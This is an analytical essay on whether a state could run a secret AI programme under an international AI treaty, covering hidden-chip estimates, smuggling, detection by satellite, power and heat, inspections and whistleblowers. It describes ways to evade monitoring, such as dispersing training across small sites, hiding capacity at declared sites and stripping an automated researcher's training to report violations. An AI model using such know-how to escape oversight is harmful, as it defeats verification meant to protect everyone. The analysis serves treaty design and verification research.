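# Whether a Secret AI Programme Could Gain a Lasting Lead over a Monitored International Consortium

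## The question and the four conditions it turns on

Several research groups have proposed that governments control the most advanced AI by treaty, roughly as they control nuclear material. Their main worry is that developers might fail to control superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The proposals differ considerably, but each would create a consortium: a group of states and companies, usually centred on the United States and China, that develop or restrict AI together and accept monitoring. No such consortium exists as of December 2026. The nearest things to it are a US–China dialogue on superintelligence and a UN call for a global framework. The dialogue, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described in November, is meant to share testing methods and open an alert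 channel for serious incidents. In Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls for states to develop a framework with independent oversight within a year.

A common objection to all such proposals is that a party would sign, start a covert programme (an AI development effort hidden from the other parties in breach of the deal) and pull ahead while everyone else kept their promises. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have drafted one of the treaties, gives a typical version: "China always breaks its word on international agreements!" China can raise the same objection about the United States.

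Most treaties survive some cheating. A state that exceeds its fishing quota gains some extra fish, and the others can punish it the next year. But if the people who worry about superintelligence are right, a state that cheated on an AI treaty and got far enough ahead might leave the others permanently unable to punish it.

An agreement could also collapse without anyone cheating. In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect each superpower to assume that the other is hiding chips, and warn that this alone could undermine the deal. Leaders might weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. So the drafters need an answer that would satisfy a suspicious rival. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing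 Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to one of the other proposals, uses "trustless" to describe a deal that each side would want even if it expected the other to cheat as much as it could.

MIRI divides its answer into verification (establishing with high confidence that the parties are following the rules) and enforcement (preventing and punishing breaches). It also assumes that governments frightened enough to sign would accept fairly invasive inspections. That is a large assumption, but anyone assessing the objection has to grant something like it, because without an agreement there is nothing to cheat on. The remaining question is whether the inspections and penalties would work.

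### What it takes to build advanced AI

Compute is processing capacity, mostly in the form of specialised chips. Developers need it to train AI models, run them and test research ideas. During training, computers adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model does well on an enormous body of data. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its later GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many.

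Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is the compute of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that 27 million H100e running for 100 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, which works out at roughly 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations per H100e per day.

The other driver is algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of about threefold a year, and progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the model architecture behind today's chatbots, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold by itself. (Data is a third input, which MIRI mostly lumps in with methods, because ways of selecting and generating data are themselves techniques that somebody has to invent.)

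If the threefold rate continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. This is awkward for treaty drafters, because an inspector who watches only for large training runs would soon miss models as capable as today's.

Automated AI research means AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Once they can do all of it, each generation helps build the next. Scher and colleagues think this feedback loop could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They cite forecasters whose median dates for full automation run from 2028 to 2033. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind Plan A, gave the end of 2028 as his median in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

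Automating AI research would let a covert programme rely less on human experts and more on hidden compute. Today the programme would have to recruit scarce experts and keep them quiet. MIRI finds this scarcity somewhat reassuring, and guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped work, progress in frontier algorithms might fall to a third of its current rate. A programme that already had AI researchers could run more copies of them instead of recruiting people, but it would need hidden chips to run the copies as well as their experiments.

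### Three designs of agreement

How much a cheat could gain depends on what everyone else is doing in the meantime, and on this the proposals diverge.

MIRI's draft treaty would halt frontier AI training under a US–China Executive Council, with room for other members. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has already exceeded the upper limit, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips, about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. At Epoch AI's rate, 16 such chips would need about eighteen months to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small laboratory could do little in secret. A hidden site with 10,000 of them could do the same in less than a day.

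Better methods would make those thresholds less effective, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances toward superintelligence or endangers verification. MIRI concedes that it does not yet have a good working definition of that research. The halt would last as long as the danger did, potentially for decades.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, usually known as Plan A, came out in July 2026 and recommends a different approach. It presents a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Development continues under a capability ceiling, which is the most capable AI that their agreement allows at a given time. The two countries raise the ceiling together, at the same rate. Existing companies still train the models, but in licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect, and they publish their research methods.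 In the mid-2030s the parties pause when AI matches or exceeds top human experts, and they use that AI to work on making its successors safe.

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and can verify what the others are doing, but there is no global regulator, as Kokotajlo explained to 80,000 Hours. Plan A also tries to make progress reversible, so that the chips built after the deal would not survive if the deal broke down. It puts the chance of anything like this plan happening at 5–20%.

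The remaining design is a single joint project. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose one highly secure institution with a monopoly on advanced AI, and a worldwide moratorium on all other training runs above a set size (they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at human level in all domains.) Member states would share the benefits. *Taking control* (2023) would also have this institution prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally.

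Belfield's version is narrower in membership and more gradual. A public–private partnership between the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs. He adds an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chip agreement would bar countries without certified regulation from importing the most advanced chips. Agreements with adversaries come last, so a rival such as China might be outside the partnership for much of its life. A state that never joined would not be cheating, and stopping it would depend more on export controls and pressure than on inspection.

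### What the covert programme would have to beat

Under a halt, the covert programme will eventually overtake the consortium even if it progresses very slowly, because the consortium is not advancing. Suppose the consortium could devote 10 million H100e to research and the programme has 100,000. The compute deficit, which is the consortium's research compute divided by the programme's, is 100. The programme's position would be hopeless if both sides were doing research, but a consortium that has banned the research is not using its 10 million H100e for it.

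A halt also makes it harder for the consortium to judge the threat. MIRI acknowledges the worry that everyone would be "flying blind" about what a hidden project could achieve. It mentions a closely supervised shadow project as a possible remedy, limited to as many chips as the authorities think a cheat might have. MIRI takes no firm position on whether this would be wise, since the shadow project would be doing the work the treaty is meant to stop.

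Under Plan A, the secret programme has to overtake a rising ceiling while the legitimate stock of chips grows. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, puts that growth at a factor of about 100 between 2030 and 2033. The gap between what the consortium could do and what it allows itself to do also grows. Companies would publish new algorithms, and the consortium would then decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought argues that a defector could gain a large advantage almost at once by using all the banned algorithms.

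In both cases a small covert programme can lead only because the others hold back. But their restraint also leaves the consortium with a large reserve of unused capacity, which it could draw on by lifting its own limits if it learned of the cheating in time. Much of the disagreement over secret programmes is about how early the consortium would have to find out.

A joint project might or might not limit its own pace. Belfield's partnership would pool its members' resources for frontier training with no general commitment to go slowly, so a covert programme would have to advance faster with a fraction of the chips. MAGIC would be slower by design. It would expand its models' capabilities gradually and stop building whenever it could not show that they were safe. During such a stop, conditions would be close to those under MIRI's halt, and a covert programme would have much the same opportunity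 to get ahead.

### The four conditions

For the objection to succeed in full, with a party signing, cheating and gaining a lasting lead, four things all have to be true:

1. The covert programme has enough unmonitored chips, meaning AI chips that the consortium's inspectors have not located or cannot check.
2. It stays secret for long enough to make use of them.
3. It progresses past the consortium despite its compute deficit.
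4. Its lead is one that neither catching up nor coercion can undo.

The words "cannot check" cover chips in known data centres whose monitoring has been compromised, as well as hidden chips. Most estimates concern hidden chips, including MIRI's guess of 10,000 to 500,000 H100e. Forethought worries more about a party that compromises the monitoring at known data centres. That party would immediately meet the condition on chips, with far more of them than it could have hidden.

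The last condition covers two ways the consortium might stop a covert programme's lead from lasting. It might catch up by releasing the compute and methods it had been holding back, or it might use coercion, from sanctions to the destruction of data centres. A covert programme has to be safe from both, but either could fail for reasons that have little to do with technology. For example, Forethought's main doubt about Plan A's threat to destroy a cheat's data centres is whether a government would carry it out, given what it would itself lose.

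Since all four conditions must hold, the chance of a lasting lead is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on those before it. If each is 50%, the chance is about 6%. If each is 80%, it is about 41%. Multiplying many probabilities tends to produce reassuringly small numbers, and there are two reasons to be careful with the method here.

A change that makes one condition easier to meet can make another harder, so an assessor has to estimate them together for a programme of a particular size and lifetime, and can't just combine the most alarming value for each. More chips would speed up research, but they also draw more power and leave more purchase records, which are among the traces inspectors would look for. A programme that stays hidden longer has more time to advance, but MIRI points out that chips burn out with use and inspectors keep looking, so the unmonitored stock should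 shrink.

The other reason is that a single cause can make several of the conditions more likely at once. If political support for the agreement faded, the consortium would probably fund fewer inspections, take longer to act on ambiguous evidence and punish confirmed violations more slowly. An assessor who estimated each probability separately, assuming a committed consortium every time, would miss this and underestimate the combined probability.

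The four conditions also set a higher bar than some people worried about cheating would accept. Scher and colleagues most fear that whoever builds superintelligence with present methods will lose control of it. A covert programme needs enough chips and time to build superintelligence, but it does not need a lasting lead for this to happen. The danger they describe would be no smaller if the consortium were close behind or even slightly ahead.

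## Estimating how many chips could be hidden

An assessor can estimate how many chips could be hidden by taking the number that factories have made and subtracting those that inspectors can trace to a known place and those that have broken. If the production figures are right, the remainder is the most that anyone could be hiding.

Bloomberg's reporters have made this comparison for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling into China, lists the other 50,000 as a possible diversion. Most of them were a newer model than the H100, so Epoch converts them to about 111,000 H100e. The gap alone doesn't prove diversion, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the chips reached China.

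Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, make the same calculation for the whole world using Epoch's public data. They start from 20.2 million AI chips, probably measured in H100e, since Epoch's smuggling study implies a world stock of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips, or 5% of the total, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

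The bound is weaker if the cheat is a government, which could take chips from a company whose purchases were all on record. The sales records would not show that the chips had moved. Epoch had located facilities holding only 15% of the 20.2 million, partly because it looked only for large ones.

The consortium would also need a physical count of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech version that could start within a year. Owners report their chips to a registry, and inspectors check a random sample in person against each chip's unique identifier. Cameras and guarded exits then keep anyone from removing the chips. The first count would be the hardest, because millions of chips are already in use and no central body has tracked them. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for suspicious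 buildings, because a state could split its hidden stock among many modest sites and link them together.

### Chips set aside before the agreement

Chips are easiest to hide before anyone has to account for them. Negotiations would give every party some warning, so a government that planned to cheat could start moving chips before the talks ended.

The concentration of AI chips makes hidden ones easier to find. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare. Astral Codex Ten points out that the largest of these use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors could trace most of the other chips through the customer records of Nvidia and its manufacturers.

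Sales records are least reliable where chips pass through middlemen. US rules require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) warns that enforcement gaps remain at resellers and distributors. If a distributor resells a chip without proper checks, the manufacturer may know only the distributor's name.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties could declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100e in the first ten days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. This would suit inspectors who were still building up their numbers, but it would also give the owner of a smaller cluster about six weeks to move it.

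Some chips would remain outside any cluster. Under MIRI's draft, governments would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100e, but they would not have to register every chip. Scher and colleagues don't expect many loose chips to be unaccounted for once inspectors have catalogued the clusters. This is plausible for hobbyists and small firms, but less plausible for a state that has had a year to prepare.

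### Chips made in secret afterwards

Once inspectors were in the factories, a covert programme would find it much harder to add new chips. Factories make advanced chips using lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The most advanced patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV lithography machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. A factory then has to package the processor with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to avoid delays in processing. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make this memory, and TSMC dominates the packaging.

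A secret factory would have to obtain all of these things without any of the few suppliers reporting it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a covert factory for frontier AI chips today, because the work is too complex and the plant too large. Monitoring the existing factories looks manageable, since Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 that make cutting-edge AI chips. MIRI suggests that inspectors could count components at each stage of production and check that the factory properly disposes of defective ones. If monitoring failed, the parties could still halt production.

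China's growing domestic chip supply is the main complication. Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them, so China, the party under suspicion, would control both the factory and its records. Chips that SMIC made before the agreement would not appear in Nvidia's or TSMC's records, so inspectors would have to reconstruct past output from whatever information China gave them, perhaps checking it against purchases of memory and machinery. Under Plan A, foreign auditors would work inside Chinese factories once the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

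China may also end ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of Plan A quotes a December 2025 Reuters report that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. It had not yet produced a working chip, and the government had set a target of 2028 for that. If China met the target, export controls on ASML's machines would no longer limit what China could build, and a later agreement would have to cover Chinese toolmakers as well as ASML.

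Secret production could also become easier because a programme needs fewer chips as AI methods improve, so a smaller or cruder factory might supply enough of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so hidden data centres would become the bigger problem first. This assumes that chipmaking stays roughly as it is, but Scher and Thiergart warn that superintelligent AI might invent ways of making chips that bypass the monitored suppliers.

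### Chips not designed for AI

A secret programme might try to make up for a shortage of AI chips with gaming processors or other consumer hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for an H100, which costs about $40,000. They have too little memory and lose time passing data to one another, so each contributes much less than its raw speed suggests.

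MIRI includes modified gaming processors in its guess about hidden chips, but thinks inspectors would very likely notice anyone buying them in bulk. Scher and Thiergart agree that informants or intelligence agencies would probably notice a large collection. They also point out that cryptocurrency miners have pooled computing hardware before, and that better methods of training across scattered machines would make such a collection more useful.

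Regulators would have to decide which chips must be registered. US export controls define an advanced chip by its total performance, its performance relative to its size and whether the maker markets it for data centres, and officials have already had to revise the definition once. Setting a treaty's threshold too high would leave useful chips unregistered, while setting it too low would subject home computers to inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of a million excludes consumer chips.

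### What Plan A and MIRI estimate

The AI Futures Project has published the most specific forecast. The forecast assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out its side of Plan A competently too. The project estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its median estimate for the covert programme is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before any allowance for detection.

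Plan A also includes a storyline in which a Chinese covert programme survives. The AI Futures Project assumes that this programme has about 500,000 H100e, compared with roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The median estimate is three times larger, at 1.5 million, and is a better starting point for a central case.

| Estimate | Hidden compute (H100e) | Share of world stock | Basis |
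|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10,000–500,000 | 0.05–2.5% of about 20 million | One researcher's guess |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million | 5% of 20.2 million | Public ownership data |
| Plan A, 80% interval | 200,000–2.8 million | 0.1–1.4% of 200 million | Diversion begun a year ahead, competent enforcement |
| Plan A, median | About 1.5 million | 0.75% of 200 million | Before allowing for detection |
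| Plan A, storyline | About 500,000 | 0.25% of 200 million | Assumed for the scenario |

The conversions for Plan A use the 2029 stock. If the world had more chips by the time the deal took effect, the same percentages would mean more hidden chips, and 1.5 million chips would be a smaller share of the total.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A also says the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% is just above the top of the 0.1–1.4% interval, so 98.5% is best read as a cautious minimum. The median estimate would mean tracing about 99.25% of the 2029 stock.

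The AI Futures Project's interval is a share of the world's compute, and China owns only part of that. The interval therefore doesn't support Astral Codex Ten's claim that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit. Epoch's figures imply that China held around a tenth of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If it still held a tenth when the deal began, 1.4% of the world's compute would be 14% of China's. If China diverted that much, American inspectors might have only about 86% of China's compute under audit.

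Much of the difference between MIRI's guess of 10,000 to 500,000 hidden H100e and Plan A's much higher estimate comes from the date. If the parties had signed when the world had 20 million H100e, Plan A's percentages would give 20,000 to 280,000, which is well inside MIRI's range. By 2029 the stock would be ten times as large, at 200 million. This is a fairly strong argument for signing early. The production records would also have to be very accurate by then, because a 1% error would be larger than Plan A's median covert programme.

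None of these estimates is a measurement. MIRI's researcher says that nobody knows the number, and Plan A's interval depends on how competent the United States turns out to be.

### What smugglers have managed

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have supplied them anyway. Epoch estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's.

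Epoch reached its estimate in two ways. First, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100e. Half of that comes from a single case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. Epoch lowered the total to allow for exaggeration, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of vendors by the chips each one sold, which gave about 700,000.

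The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumes about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged diversions really happened, the true total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and under 190,000 at 80%.

Other researchers have reached similar totals. The newsletter ChinaTalk published an estimate of 452,000 H100e, well within Epoch's range. But ChinaTalk's analyst started from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Epoch used the same work to help count vendors. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be.

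Plan A's interval stops at 1.4% of world compute, while Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is 3%. Plan A counts only chips that China could acquire undetected, and some of the smuggled chips had already been discovered. But even without the 282,000 H100e in the known cases, about 380,000 remain, or 1.7% of world compute, which is still above Plan A's upper bound. The AI Futures Project is in effect assuming that the United States would do considerably better at preventing smuggling than it did in 2024 and 2025.

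There are good reasons to expect that it would. The smugglers faced no global chip registry and no foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, and Chinese law allowed vendors to resell the chips. Under a treaty, Beijing would have promised to help stop the trade. Many of the smuggled chips also probably went to companies that wanted them for ordinary business, and inspectors with access to those companies could find them. Epoch's total may be too high, since courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

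On the other hand, smugglers had to find customers and make a profit, while a government could pay whatever it liked. It could also requisition chips that were imported legally or made domestically, neither of which Epoch's estimate covers. Epoch's figures indicate that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100e from these two sources by the end of 2025, nearly twice as much as from smuggling. The same 3% share would also be 6 million H100e in 2029, four times Plan A's median.

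The estimate depends heavily on the year before the deal, when most of Plan A's diversion takes place. Inspectors would not yet have any treaty rights, and the United States would still be relying on export controls and intelligence. Epoch studied those conditions. An assessor who doubts that the United States would tighten these measures in time should use a figure closer to the smugglers' 3% than to Plan A's median.

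### How quickly the hidden stock would shrink

Chips wear out, and a covert programme cut off from new supplies could not replace them. If it starts with 500,000 H100e and loses 15% of its remaining stock each year, it has 425,000 after one year and about 98,000 (500,000 × 0.85¹⁰) after ten.

Even so, the programme would get about 2.7 million chip-years of computing over the ten years, compared with 5 million if no chips broke. Nearly half of the 2.7 million would come in the first three years, so attrition constrains a programme that has to wait decades more than one that hopes to finish quickly.

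The 15% rate is an assumption, and the evidence for any rate is poor. MIRI knows of no good estimate of how long chips take to burn out. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion believed that most chips break after about five years of use, but offered no data.

The best measurements show how much hardware is out of action at a given time, rather than how much is permanently lost each year. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on a computing system that included H100s and the older A100s. It projected that operators of larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cope with failures. This does not support an annual loss of 15%, because a chip that fails and is working again the next day adds to the need for spares without reducing the stock.

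The number of surviving chips depends heavily on the true failure rate. At 5% a year, about 299,000 of the 500,000 chips would survive the decade, but at 30% only about 14,000 would. A programme could also preserve some chips by leaving them switched off, though it could not use them for research in the meantime. Until someone publishes data on permanent failures, a cautious assessor should use the lower rate and not count on faster losses.

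Even a high attrition rate helps only if the supply of new chips is cut off. In the 15% example, if 30,000 H100e leaked in each year, the programme would have about 259,000 after ten years instead of 98,000. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought 480,000 H100e into China in 2025 alone, sixteen times the annual leak in this example.

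## Estimating how long it could stay secret

Hidden chips are useful to a covert programme only while the programme stays secret. Estimating how long that might be requires a detection rate, which is the chance per year that the consortium obtains convincing evidence of a covert programme. Nobody has measured this rate for AI, because there is no treaty yet to violate. The best substitute is to assess what each kind of evidence could reveal and compare the result with past secret weapons programmes.

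The evidence also has to come in time. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want reliable warnings that arrive before the cheating party has gained any meaningful advantage.

### What satellites can see

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat makes the site recognisable from above. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts (MW). That is enough to need cooling towers or large chillers, even though the building might cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside a small building looks odd. The chillers for 1,000 H100e look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 H100e has no distinctive features visible from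 above.

In the main test of this, Joshua Clymer built software to pick out data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten take 10,000 H100e as the smallest site that satellites can practically detect, but they acknowledge that the figure rests on this one study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. With concealment, they think inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

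A trained imagery analyst is less optimistic about finding even very large sites by satellite. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, she concludes that satellites are good at tracking construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because many look like any other large building. She tracked the construction of one data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find sites for their public catalogue using news reports and their own earlier work as well as satellite images.

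Satellite images don't show the chips inside a building, so analysts infer the computing power from the cooling equipment. For xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, this method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The 300 MW difference between the low and high estimates could power roughly 300,000 H100 equivalents. A state could therefore add a large covert programme to a declared site that satellite images would not reveal.

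Satellite detection will also get harder as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6x per year. After four years at that rate, a 10 MW site could run about 65,000 H100e instead of 10,000. Plan A's median covert programme of 1.5 million H100e would need about 1,500 MW with actual H100s, but only 230 MW with chips four years newer. A programme that had set aside older chips would not get this benefit.

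### Power and heat

Data centres run day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night. Inspectors with access to a utility's records could look for customers whose demand never falls. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories also have flat demand. They cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

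Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They doubt that anyone could find a secret site by looking for a load that small. The suspected state may also control the utility, in which case inspectors would be relying on that state for their data. Wasil and colleagues suggest that spies could obtain the grid records instead.

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because heat is harder to falsify than records, though they accept that a state could try to disguise the heat or discharge it somewhere less conspicuous. Evidence for the method is still limited. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research, and mentions a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across.

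### Small sites and dispersed training

Missing the small sites matters because a programme may not need all its chips in one place. Developers can already train one model across several data centres, and the techniques are improving. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. They think a state would happily pay for this even if it cost 30% more than using a single site. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues pessimistically assume that spreading out the work will barely reduce efficiency.

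This is the main reason that several verification papers favour tracking chips over searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart add that most data centres are irrelevant to an AI treaty, since over 80% of the industry's electricity goes to other kinds of computing. Some of those buildings house classified government networks, and their owners would resist inspection. Nuclear inspectors made a similar choice. Allison and Herzog's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) explains that a state can assemble a bomb in a small laboratory, so monitoring has concentrated on uranium and plutonium production, which is much easier to observe.

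Chip tracking cannot locate chips that were already missing when the count began. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding these hidden chips is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as AI methods improve.

At its most dispersed, a secret programme could train across thousands of clusters, each too small to require registration. MIRI's draft treaty originally set the registration threshold by computing power alone, at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulated how well training would work across many small sites, then proposed that clusters also have to register if they have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

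MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters, and would require five times as many clusters. The evader would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. These figures are rough because they are extrapolated from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried, but it is hard to imagine keeping that many sites secret for long.

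A government might ignore the threshold, put a few thousand chips in each of 100 buildings, and rely on nobody finding them. The lower threshold would still help, because possessing an unregistered cluster would itself be a breach, and inspectors who found one would not have to prove what it was for.

### Inspections and checks on declared chips

Visits to declared data centres would show whether the registered chips were still there, but finding out what the chips were doing would be much harder. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave outsiders "in the dark about who uses it".

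*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to check how chips are being used. The chips could keep a secure log of their work, devices on the network cables could record the data passing between chips, or sensors could measure the power each chip draws. Inspectors would then rerun a sample of the declared work and see whether the results and the total amount of computing matched the owner's account. An owner also running a secret project would have computing time that it could not explain.

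None of these technical checks is ready yet. Precise measurement might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the checks until researchers solve several open problems. Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. An agreement signed before then would have to depend more on inspectors with direct access to the machines and code. In extreme cases, inspectors could insist that the owner switch the chips off.

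Checks on declared chips can reveal very little about undeclared ones. To find those, inspectors would need the right to enter a suspicious building at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right for any facility in any member state, and the host cannot refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses it as a model for AI inspections, although no country has ever exercised it. One likely reason is that a government requesting an inspection publicly accuses another of cheating, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

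Inspectors might be more likely to find a secret project through its documents than through its buildings. Scher points out that researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search of files and computers could find a project whose hardware was somewhere else.

### Staff, whistleblowers and spies

A covert programme needs people who know about it, and any of them might talk. Scher lists eight ways to find covert projects and puts whistleblowers first. He would offer them anonymity, asylum for their families and rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid more than $2 billion to informants since 2010.

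A state would try to stop its staff from reaching the inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring it to regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. If every visit lasted the same amount of time, the employer could not tell who had reported something. The state might leave the covert programme's staff off its list of relevant employees, but inspectors could compare the list with publication records and social media to see who was missing.

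A secret programme has been detected before because specialists dropped out of public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. AI researchers would be fairly easy to track in the same way. Scher thinks a reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, and fewer have the skills to advance it. It would be noticeable if several hundred of them left their jobs.

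The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people are involved. Suppose each insider has a 0.1% chance per year of giving convincing evidence to the other side, independently of the rest. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4. A covert programme of that size would have a 25% chance of exposure each year (1 − 0.999²⁸⁷). The chance would be 71% for a programme with 1,254 people, the number of contributors to Google's Gemini, and only 5% for a programme with 50.

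These numbers depend on the assumed 0.1%, which could be badly wrong for a closed society. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet no senior scientist defected until 14 years after a treaty banned it. If 30,000 people worked on it, that is one such defection per 420,000 person-years. At that rate, a programme the size of GPT-4's would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposure in a year. The Soviet case is extreme, because most of the staff probably knew too little to expose the whole programme and they had no inspectors to talk to, but it shows that a large workforce doesn't guarantee a leak.

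Automated AI research would weaken this source of evidence, since fewer people would know about the programme. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still know, such as the leaders who ordered the project and the staff who maintain the data centres. They also suggest requiring developers to train automated researchers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheat could remove that training, but the person assigned to remove it could also report the violation.

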